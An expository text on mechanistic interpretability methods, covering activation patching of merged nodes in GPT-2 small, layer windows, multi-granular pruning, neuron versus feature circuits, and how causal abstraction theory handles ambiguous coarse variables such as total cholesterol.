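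In the third example, the vector $(v_1, v_2)$ is $(2, 1)$ on the clean prompt. Instead of describing it by these two coordinates, we can turn the axes by 45 degrees and use

$$u_1 = \frac{v_1 + v_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{v_1 - v_2}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

The metric is then $\sqrt{2}\,u_1$. Replacing $u_1$ has an effect of 3, and replacing $u_2$ has no effect, even though its value changes from 0.71 to 0. The vector and the metric are the same as before, but now only one coordinate has an effect instead of two. So the number of nodes with an effect can depend on the choice of axes as well as on the model.

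The merged effects in the table assume that all parts take their values from one reference prompt. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give a reason for this. Suppose three layers all compute the same function $f$ and a later component averages their outputs. If the replacements all come from one prompt $x'$, the average is $f(x')$, the value the model produces on $x'$. If each comes from a different prompt, the average may be a value that no prompt produces. Replacing the parts with values from different prompts is therefore a different experiment from replacing the merged node.

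For larger sets, Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that the merged effect is the sum of the separate effects plus one cross-interaction term for every subset of two or more nodes. In $\max(a, b, c)$ with all three inputs at 1, replacing any one or two has no effect, so the merged effect of 1 comes entirely from the three-way term. A set of 26 heads has about 67 million interaction terms, so measuring a circuit's heads one by one, or even in pairs, is not enough to calculate its effect unless most of the terms are negligible.

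### Groups of heads in GPT-2 small

Vaidvanathan and colleagues also measured merged effects for the name task using the same 1,000 pairs of prompts as for single heads. They replaced each head at all positions.

| Heads replaced | Number | Effect on the logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' circuit | 26 | 4.75 |
| All heads outside the circuit | 118 | 1.44 |
| All heads | 144 | 3.68 |

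Replacing the whole set does less damage than replacing the 26 circuit heads alone, and this was also true on 860 of the 1,000 individual pairs. The separate effects of the two groups add up to 6.19, so the cross-interaction is about −2.52.

Replacing the other 118 heads lowers the metric by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, but raises it by about 1.08 when the circuit has already been replaced. The outside heads therefore help the model when the circuit is working and push it toward the wrong name when it isn't. Each of these effects, 1.44 and about −1.08, was measured in one state of the circuit, so neither is the effect of the outside heads in general.

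The circuit's share of the behaviour is just as hard to determine. Replacing the circuit removes 129% of what replacing every head removes, but replacing everything else leaves 61%, so the two measurements suggest different shares. They would agree if the cross-interaction were zero.

The same calculation for smaller groups shows how particular heads depend on each other. Replacing the three name movers makes head 10.2 more important, as mentioned earlier, and increases the effects of the backup heads 10.6 and 11.9 by 0.10 and 0.07. The effect of head 11.2 changes sign, from −0.36 in the intact model to +0.24 once the name movers are replaced. Adding up separate effects would therefore make a merged node of 11.2 and the name movers look less important than the name movers alone, when it is more important.

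Heads that work in sequence show the opposite pattern. Suppose $b$ copies $a$ and the metric equals $b$. Replacing $a$, $b$ or both has an effect of 1, so the cross-interaction is −1. The S-inhibition heads rely on signals from the duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads. The cross-interaction is negative for all 36 pairs of one S-inhibition head and one of these nine earlier heads, ranging from −0.004 to −0.503.

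The negative name movers also depend on the S-inhibition heads. Replacing head 8.6 weakens the harmful effect of 10.7 from −1.25 to −0.62 and that of 11.10 from −0.83 to −0.41. These cross-interactions are positive because the later heads do less harm.

### Whole layers and windows of layers

Treating a layer as one node merges its heads, so their effects can cancel as in $a - b$. Layer 10 of GPT-2 small could be an example on the name task, because it contains a name mover and several backups but also the negative name mover 10.7. If someone replaces the whole layer at once, the helpful and harmful effects may partly cancel. A search that starts with whole layers and examines individual heads only in those with large effects could then miss 10.7, even though its separate effect is one of the largest. A layer is a more reasonable node when the effects of its heads mostly have the same sign.

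Another way to merge nodes is to combine neighbouring layers. In 2022, Meng and colleagues restored the MLPs of several adjacent layers together to find where GPT-2 XL recalls facts, moving this window through the model one layer at a time. Zhang and Nanda later tested whether a window's effect equals the sum of its layers' separate effects. They restored each MLP separately at the last token of the subject, added up the effects for neighbouring layers, and compared the highest sum in the middle layers with the highest effect from restoring a window's layers together.

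| Layers in the window | Peak with the window, relative to the sum | Share of the window's peak missing from the sum |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.40 | 29% |
| 5 | 1.75 | 43% |
| 10 | 1.59 | 37% |

These results use the original study's settings, which add noise to the subject and measure the probability of the right answer. In other settings, the peak for windows was typically at least 20% above the sum. The last column is only a rough measure of the cross-interaction, because the two peaks may fall at different layers. The single-layer peak near layer 15 was fairly weak.

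Zhang and Nanda suggest two explanations. One is that if we restore only layer 15's MLP, layer 16's MLP still reads a corrupted residual stream and may write a corrupted output, which restoring both prevents. The other is that the layers carry out an important step together that none can do alone. Under either explanation, the effect is real but belongs to the whole window, not to its middle layer. Zhang and Nanda recommend trying single layers first and using windows only if the single-layer effects are small.

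Another drawback of windows is that they overlap. The five-layer windows centred on layers 15 and 16 share four layers, so they don't divide the model into separate nodes. One strong layer raises the scores of all five windows that contain it, so a plot of the scores shows a broad peak even if only that layer matters.

### Pruning at several sizes at once

Instead of fixing one node size in advance, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, search several sizes together. They give every block, head and neuron a mask $m$ between 0 and 1 and run the clean and reference prompts side by side. Each node then passes on a mixture of its two values:

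$$m \cdot n_{\text{clean}} + (1 - m) \cdot n_{\text{ref}}.$$

Gradient descent adjusts all the masks at once. The loss rewards predictions close to the full model's and a clear margin for the right answer, and it penalises every mask that stays open. At the end, each mask becomes 0 or 1, and closing a block also closes everything inside it. For GPT-2 small, the method trains 55,465 numbers, too few for separate masks at each position, which means it merges positions.

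The table shows how much they removed for three tasks. The pronoun task is to continue a sentence about a person with "he" or "she", and the year task is to continue with a later year.

| Part removed | Name task | Pronoun task | Year task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention blocks | 50.0% | 16.7% | 58.3% |
| Heads | 76.4% | 77.8% | 93.8% |
| MLP blocks | 50.0% | 75.0% | 50.0% |
| Neurons inside the MLPs | 73.6% | 91.1% | 90.9% |
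| Numbers in the MLPs' outputs | 59.9% | 86.3% | 83.7% |
| *Accuracy of what remains* | *95.8%* | *98.4%* | *99.2%* |

For both the name task and the year task, the search removed half of the MLP blocks, along with their neurons. It then removed 47% of the neurons in the remaining blocks for the name task and 82% for the year task. The tasks therefore differ in the number of neurons removed but not in the number of blocks, although Haider and colleagues describe most MLP blocks as essential for the name task and dispensable for the year task.

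They compare their circuits with circuits found by removing arrows between heads and MLPs. On the name task, the arrow-based methods removed no MLP block and almost no individual neurons. This is little evidence about the model, since a method that treats an MLP as one node can't discard part of it. Their circuit is smaller but matches the full model's predictions less closely than the best arrow-based circuit, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.466 compared with 0.169.

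A pruned circuit also doesn't necessarily contain the nodes with the largest separate effects. In the example with $\max(a, b)$, the smallest circuit that preserves the metric contains either $a$ or $b$, and the choice is arbitrary. In the example with $a - b$, it contains neither. Something similar may explain why the pruned circuit for the name task has no attention in layer 8, although head 8.6 has a large positive effect in Vaidvanathan and colleagues' noising results. The two studies also used different sentences and reference prompts, so the results don't necessarily conflict.

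Haider and colleagues acknowledge that their masks don't show which of the remaining nodes exchange information. On Llama-3.2-1B, five runs with different random seeds selected mostly the same heads.

Mixing node sizes can also bias a search toward one kind of node. *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* looks for groups of components that have a large effect together. When heads and neurons were in a single pool, the search selected neurons almost exclusively. Neurons outnumbered heads 64 to 1 in GPT-2 medium, and their combined effect was much stronger. The search found useful combinations of both only after the neurons were grouped into about as many nodes as there were heads. Kramár and colleagues avoid the problem by reporting attention nodes and neurons separately.

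### Neurons, features and directions

Splitting nodes more finely than heads and MLPs raises the question from the third example of which axes to use. In the residual stream, the standard axes have no special status. If we rotated the stream and adjusted every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, the logits would stay the same (leaving aside normalisation), but the effect of "coordinate 5" could be completely different. Inside an MLP, the axes do matter because the nonlinear function acts on each number separately, so rotating the numbers before that function would change the calculation.

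Neurons are natural units of the calculation but not necessarily of meaning, so researchers use sparse autoencoders and transcoders to look for other directions.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues describe a simpler split of an activation into its projection onto a chosen subspace and the remainder. When the metric is $v_1 + v_2$, the projection onto the direction $(1, 1)$ has the whole effect and the remainder has none. If the metric combines the two parts nonlinearly, their effects don't generally add up to the effect of the whole vector.

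Researchers now disagree about how much better sparse autoencoder features are than neurons. Marks and colleagues needed about 1,500 neurons to account for half of Pythia-70M's behaviour on subject-verb agreement, but only about 100 features to account for most of it. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that about 100 MLP neurons are enough to control a model's behaviour on the same benchmark. They conclude that circuits made of neurons are as small as circuits made of features.

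Part of the gap may come from how each team scored its neurons and what it counted as a neuron. Given the newer result, we at least can't safely assume that the figure of 1,500 applies to neurons in general. Arora and colleagues also studied questions that ask for the capital of the state a city is in. They found small groups of neurons for the intermediate step, and could change the answer by altering those groups. Their method needs no second network, so it has no error terms to account for.

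### What each size costs

Exact patching takes one forward pass per node for each pair of prompts. Chinchilla has 2.7 billion neuron nodes on a 1,024-token prompt, so patching them all for one pair would take a month at a thousand forward passes per second. Merging each neuron's positions into one node would reduce the number of nodes to about 2.6 million.

The number of possible arrows grows even faster than the number of nodes, with its square. GPT-2 small has more than 600 million possible arrows between MLP neurons in different layers, even when each neuron counts as one node across all token positions.

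Testing features takes less compute than their total number suggests, because most are inactive on any given prompt. Kramár and colleagues cite autoencoders with 10 to 20 active features at each position for an MLP with 500 neurons. Using a reference prompt means also testing the features that are active only on that prompt, which at most doubles the number.

Merging nodes temporarily can save time. Kramár and colleagues test a method that patches fixed blocks of nodes and then examines the individual nodes in the blocks with the largest effects. With a million nodes in blocks of 1,000, measuring every block and then every node in ten of them takes 11,000 forward passes. The method can miss effects like those in the earlier examples. If $a$ and $b$ in $a - b$ fall into the same block, the block scores 0, so its nodes are not examined individually. If $a$ and $b$ in $\max(a, b)$ share a block,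 the block scores 1, but each node inside it scores 0.

Another method replaces random sets of nodes, and estimates a node's effect as the average effect of the sets that contain it minus the average effect of the sets that don't. The estimate is accurate if the nodes don't interact. For $\max(a, b)$, suppose each node enters a set with probability $p$. A set that contains $a$ has an effect of 1 if it also contains $b$, and a set without $a$ has no effect, so the estimate for $a$ is $p$ instead of 0. Kramár and colleagues prove that the error is proportional to $p$ for a simple kind of interaction. The error can be useful here, because it is the only sign in any of these single-node scores that $a$ matters.

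Attribution patching takes much less compute than exact patching, but it assumes that the metric changes linearly between the two values. Nanda suspected that this assumption is less accurate for whole layers and residual streams than for small nodes, because larger changes bring in more nonlinear effects. Kramár and colleagues also think this is likely but didn't test it. They recommend gradient estimates for heads and neurons, and exact patching for layers, which are few enough to patch one at a time.

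Accurate gradient estimates for small nodes don't guarantee an accurate estimate for a group of them. Suppose ten nodes each have the value 0.1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the reference prompt, and the metric is the square of their sum. Replacing one node's value with its reference value lowers the metric from 1 to 0.81, an effect of 0.19, which is close to the gradient estimate of 0.2. Replacing all ten has an effect of 1, but the estimate is 2, because the gradient estimate for a merged node is always the sum of the estimates for its parts. Splitting the merged node makes each estimate more accurate because most of the error moves into interactions between the parts, which the method doesn't measure.

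### The residual stream as a bottleneck

The whole residual vector at the end of a layer is the best candidate for a node whose effect doesn't depend on the rest of the model, but it is also one of the coarsest nodes and is hard to interpret. Mueller calls it a causal bottleneck because all the information from earlier layers has to pass through it. Heads, neurons and features are easier to understand, but he sees no reason to expect bottlenecks among them.

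For the bottleneck to be complete, the node has to include the residual stream at every position. Replacing it then gives exactly the output of the reference run, so its effect is $Y(x) - Y(x')$. Noising and denoising agree, and there is no interaction, because nothing bypasses the node. But the effect is also the same after every layer. In Vaidvanathan and colleagues' experiment, it would be 3.68 after both layer 0 and layer 10. The architecture guarantees that it equals the total effect of the prompt, even in a model with random weights, so measuring it gives no evidence about how the model performs the task.

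Splitting the residual stream by position, as Nanda did in the experiment with the two givers of the bag, makes the measurement informative. The stream at one position is no longer a complete bottleneck, because later heads can move information in from other positions. The exception is the final position after the last attention block, because no heads follow it.

A subspace of the vector at one position would be easier still to interpret, but information could also bypass it through the rest of the vector. Mueller suggests looking for bottlenecks that people can interpret and measuring how common they are. For example, a model might send all its information about which name is repeated through a few directions at one position. Unlike the bottleneck in the full residual stream, this one would be learned, and researchers would have to test for it on each task.

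## When setting a coarser variable is ambiguous

A merged node's value includes the value of every part, so setting it means choosing a value for each part. Researchers often describe models with variables that keep less information, such as the sum of several heads' outputs, or whether a head attends to the right name. Many different settings of the parts can give such a summary variable the same value, and these settings may affect the output differently. When they do, setting the summary variable to a given value is ambiguous and has no single effect.

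*Causal Abstraction* uses the term "variable merge" for combining nodes while keeping all their values, and "value merge" for treating several values of a node as one. A value merge discards information, which can make an explanation better. In an example from the philosopher Yablo, a trained bird pecks at anything red. If the target is crimson, it would be misleading to say the bird pecked because the target was crimson, since it would also have pecked at scarlet. "Red" is a good summary because every shade of red has the same effect on the bird.

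### Total cholesterol

*Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (Spirtes and Scheines, 2004) describes a summary that works less well, total cholesterol. It combines LDL, which raises the risk of heart disease, and HDL, which lowers it. In the paper's invented example, each component is either low or high, and the total is medium if exactly one is high. The table also shows a variant in which only the total matters.

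| HDL | LDL | Total | Risk of heart disease | Risk if only the total matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| high | low | medium | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| low | high | medium | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| high | high | high | 0.3 | 0.8 |

With the main set of risks, setting the total to medium gives a risk of 0.1 or 0.8, depending on which component is high. In the example population, 20% of people have high HDL and 40% have high LDL, independently of each other, so the overall risk is 0.48. Setting the total to medium could therefore lower the risk or raise it.

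A randomised trial wouldn't reveal this ambiguity, because it would measure only the effect of the drug or diet it used, not the different effect of reaching the same total cholesterol another way. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald et al., 2017) reports that diet experiments reached opposite conclusions about total cholesterol, and attributes this to treating the total as a causal variable.

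In the variant, both ways of reaching a medium total give a risk of 0.3, so Spirtes and Scheines call the effect determinate. But the same intervention can have a determinate effect on one outcome and not on another. In their example, HDL also causes a second disease, whose probability is 0.9 if HDL is high and 0.2 if it is low. Setting the total to medium doesn't determine which probability applies.

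The same ambiguity arises in simple arithmetic. Let $t = a + b$ and $Y = 2a + b$. We can set $t$ to 1 with $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, which gives $Y = 2$, or with $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, which gives $Y = 1$. If $a$ and $b$ can be any numbers that sum to 1, then $Y = a + 1$ can be any number. But if $Y = f(a + b)$ for some function $f$, setting $t$ to 1 always gives $Y = f(1)$. Setting a summary such as $t$ to a value has a determinate effect on $Y$ exactly when all settings of its parts that produce that value give the same $Y$.

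### Sums of heads

The sum of a layer's head outputs at one position is a safe summary, because everything later, including the MLP of the same layer, depends on those outputs only through their sum. For example, adding a vector $d$ to the output of head 9.6 and subtracting it from the output of head 9.9 at the same position wouldn't change the logits.

The architecture guarantees this for any prompt and any weights. In the cholesterol variant, by contrast, the effect is determinate only because two risks both happen to be 0.3. Spirtes and Scheines note that faithfulness, a common assumption in causal inference, rules out such coincidences, so they have to modify it to allow for determinate effects.

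Setting the sum of heads from different layers can be ambiguous, because components between them read the earlier head's output but not the later one's. Suppose an early head adds $a$ to the residual stream, an MLP reads $a$ and adds a second copy, and a later head adds $b$. Together they add $2a + b$, so setting the heads' sum $a + b$ to 1 gives 2 if $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, but 1 if $a = 0$ and $b = 1$.

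The sum of the outputs of name movers 9.9 and 10.0 in GPT-2 small is an example. If we move a vector $d$ from the output of 10.0 to the output of 9.9, the sum stays the same, but the MLP of layer 9 and the other heads of layer 10 now receive a different input. The sum determines what the two heads add directly to the logits (leaving aside normalisation), but not their total effect.

The residual stream after layer 10 also contains the outputs of both heads. It is a safe summary if we take it at every position, because the earlier layers can affect the model's output only through it.

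### What "attends to the name" leaves open

A yes/no property discards much more information than a sum does. Suppose we count a head as attending to "Mary" if its attention weight on "Mary" is above 0.5. Suppose also that full attention to "Mary" adds 3 to the logit difference, full attention to "John" subtracts 3, and attention to "When" adds nothing. The table shows five possible attention patterns.

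| Attention weights | Attends to "Mary"? | Added to the logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 on "Mary" | yes | 3 |
| 0.6 on "Mary", 0.4 on "When" | yes | 1.8 |
| 0.6 on "Mary", 0.4 on "John" | yes | 0.6 |
| 1.0 on "When" | no | 0 |
| 1.0 on "John" | no | −3 |

Changing the property from yes to no can lower the logit difference by as little as 0.6 or as much as 6. Even the full list of attention weights doesn't determine the head's output, which also depends on the vectors at the positions it attends to. A weight of 1.0 on position 2 makes the head copy "Mary" in the clean run, but "Alice" if the vector at position 2 comes from the reference prompt.

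Activation patching inserts one particular vector, so it isn't itself ambiguous in this way. The ambiguity arises when a researcher reports the result as the effect of "stopping the head from attending to the name". Another researcher could also stop the head from attending to the name, by sending its attention to a different word, and measure a different effect.

### When a coarse model agrees with a fine one

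Rubenstein and colleagues give a condition for two causal models to be consistent descriptions of the same system at different levels of detail. It uses two translations. The function $\tau$ turns a state of the fine model into a state of the coarse model, for instance by replacing HDL and LDL with their total. The function $\omega$ turns an intervention on the fine model into one on the coarse model. The coarse model is an "exact transformation" of the fine one if, for every intervention $i$ that we allow on the fine model,

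$$\tau\big(P_{\text{fine}}^{\text{do}(i)}\big) = P_{\text{coarse}}^{\text{do}(\omega(i))}.$$

Here $P^{\text{do}(i)}$ is the probability distribution over a model's variables after intervention $i$. Intervening on the fine model and then summarising the result must give the same distribution as translating the intervention and applying it to the coarse model; that is, the two routes must commute. Rubenstein and colleagues also require that every coarse intervention is the translation of at least one fine intervention, and that $\omega$ preserves order. If one intervention extends another by setting more variables, its translation must extend or equal the other's.

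We can check the condition on the cholesterol example:

1. Let $i_1$ set HDL to low and LDL to high, and let $i_2$ set HDL to high and LDL to low.
2. Both make the total medium, so $\omega$ has to translate both into "set the total to medium".
3. On the left side of the equation, the risk of heart disease is 0.8 for $i_1$ and 0.1 for $i_2$.
4. The right side is the same for both, so it can't match both risks.

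The main example therefore has no consistent coarse model in which total cholesterol is the only cause of heart disease. In the variant where only the total matters, the left side is 0.3 both times, and the condition holds if the coarse model leaves out the disease caused by HDL.

Summarising the outcome can also restore consistency. Suppose $Z_1 = 2W_1 + W_2$ and $Z_2 = W_2$. If we set the average of $W_1$ and $W_2$ to 0.5, $Z_1$ is 2 for $W = (1, 0)$ and 1 for $W = (0, 1)$, but the average of $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ is 1 either way. Here $W_1$ and $W_2$ each have a total influence of 2 on the outcomes. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that such averages always satisfy the condition if every cause has the same total influence.

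Whether the condition holds also depends on which interventions we allow. If we allow only $i_1$ as a way to reach a medium total, the coarse model can give a risk of 0.8. In a more extreme case from *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024), a coarse model satisfies the condition despite leaving out a real causal link, because the set of allowed interventions is so small.

Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, consider the condition too weak for such reasons. They show that two completely unrelated models can be exact transformations of each other if each is certain to be in one particular state and nobody may intervene on either. They propose several stricter conditions. The one they call strong abstraction makes three changes:

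- The two routes must agree in every context (every setting of the factors that come from outside the model), so a convenient probability distribution can't hide a disagreement.
- The summary determines which interventions correspond. Setting only HDL to low has no coarse counterpart, for example, because the total could still be low or medium.
- Every fine intervention that has a counterpart must satisfy the condition, and every coarse intervention must be the counterpart of at least one fine intervention. Nobody can make total cholesterol consistent by excluding $i_2$.

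They expect a special case, constructive abstraction, to be the most useful in practice. It requires each coarse variable to summarise its own group of fine variables, with no overlap between groups. Their example of overlap is a grid of 100 × 100 black or white pixels, where one variable counts the black pixels in the upper half and another counts those in the left half. The halves share 2,500 pixels, so the counts can differ by at most 2,500, and setting one can restrict the values the other can take.

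Beckers and Halpern conjectured that strong abstractions are always constructive, perhaps under a few technical conditions. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) gives examples of strong abstractions that aren't constructive. Whether these examples refute the conjecture depends on the conditions, which Beckers and Halpern didn't spell out.

### Testing coarse models of neural networks

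*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) applies constructive abstraction with a neural network as the fine model and a simple algorithm as the coarse one. It tests whether the two agree using interchange interventions, in which researchers patch a group of neurons with its values from another input, make the matching change in the algorithm, and compare the outputs.

Taking the new values from real inputs excludes many settings that the network never produces on its own. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) suggests that this may be the more natural choice for neural networks. It reduces the ambiguity, but some remains because several real activations can have the same summary.

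*Causal Abstraction* gives an example where the ambiguity doesn't affect the answer. A handmade network receives two pairs of shapes and answers "true" if both pairs match or neither does. Four of its neurons correspond to a yes/no variable in the algorithm, "the first pair matches". These neurons have different values for a triangle with a square than for a triangle with a pentagon, although the variable is "no" for both. The rest of the network gives the same answer either way, and in the paper's code the network and the algorithm agree on all the corresponding interventions. If the metric were the numerical score behind the answer, the effect of setting the variable to "no" could be ambiguous, because the score depends on how different the shapes' encodings are.

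Another example in *Causal Abstraction* works less well than the paper claims. A small network finds the larger of two positive numbers $x_1$ and $x_2$ by calculating

$$y_1 = \max(0, x_1 - x_2), \quad y_2 = \max(0, x_2 - x_1), \quad Z = \tfrac{1}{2}(y_1 + y_2 + x_1 + x_2).$$

The paper replaces $y_1$ and $y_2$ with the yes/no variable "$x_1$ is at least as large as $x_2$". Its coarse model outputs $x_1$ if the variable is "yes" and $x_2$ if it is "no". The output is correct for any pair of inputs, but not when someone sets the variable directly.

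With inputs 1 and 3, setting the variable to "yes" makes the coarse model output 1. To do the same in the network, we can take $y_1$ and $y_2$ from an input pair where the first number is larger. The pair (5, 2) gives an output of $\frac{1}{2}(3 + 0 + 1 + 3) = 3.5$, while (2, 1) gives 2.5. The outputs differ because the coarse variable omits the size of the difference between the two numbers, which the network uses to compute its output.

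A network can therefore answer every question correctly without matching the algorithm. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) describes a case in which the network and the algorithm give different answers after an interchange intervention. This may happen because the researcher chose the wrong axes. For a network trained on the task with two pairs of shapes, researchers could learn a rotation of the activations under which the algorithm became a valid coarse model.

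### Averaging over the underlying settings

One could reply that the ambiguity disappears once someone specifies how likely each way of setting the summary is. Spirtes and Scheines mention this possibility, along with reporting the full range of effects or answering "can't tell". Write $\pi(z \mid v)$ for the probability of using the setting $z$ of the parts to give the summary $s$ the value $v$. The average outcome is then

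$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid \text{do}(s \leftarrow v)] = \sum_z \pi(z \mid v)\, \mathbb{E}[Y \mid \text{do}(z)].$$

This is a definite number, but it depends on $\pi$. If $Y = 2a + b$ and we set $t$ to 1 by using $a = 1$, $b = 0$ a fraction $q$ of the time and $a = 0$, $b = 1$ the rest of the time, the average of $Y$ is $1 + q$. For cholesterol, if a fraction $q$ of people reach a medium total with high LDL, the average risk is $0.1 + 0.7q$.

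| How people reach a medium total | $q$ | Risk | Compared with the overall risk of 0.48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always with high LDL | 1 | 0.80 | higher |
| In the same proportions as the population | 0.73 | 0.61 | higher |
| Equally often with high LDL and high HDL | 0.5 | 0.45 | lower |
| Always with high HDL | 0 | 0.10 | lower |

The distribution can therefore change the sign of the effect, even though HDL and LDL influence the heart in the same way in every row.

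The population's proportions give the right risk for a person who already has a medium total, but a drug that mainly raises HDL wouldn't reproduce those proportions. Similarly, we could define the effect of "attending to the name" as an average over the outputs that head 9.9 produces when it attends to the right name on the task's prompts. This average wouldn't necessarily predict what happens when someone redirects the head's attention by hand.

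The effect of setting an ambiguous summary depends on $\pi$ as well as on the distribution of prompts. Even for a single prompt, we need $\pi$ to get one definite effect, whereas for an ordinary node the clean prompt and a replacement value are enough.

The usual score for a coarse model of a neural network is the proportion of interchange interventions on which the two give the same output, so it also depends on the distribution of interventions. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) instead uses the largest disagreement between the two models, which requires no probabilities but still depends on which interventions we allow. In the cholesterol example, the best single figure by this standard is 0.45, which is off by 0.35 for both ways of reaching a medium total.

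Reporting the range of effects seems better than reporting only an average. If the range is narrow, setting the summary variable is nearly unambiguous and the average loses little. If the range is as wide as 0.1 to 0.8, the average omits the most important fact about the intervention, which is how much its effect varies, and it is better to work with the parts separately. Rubenstein and colleagues likewise say that LDL and HDL need to be considered separately for heart disease.
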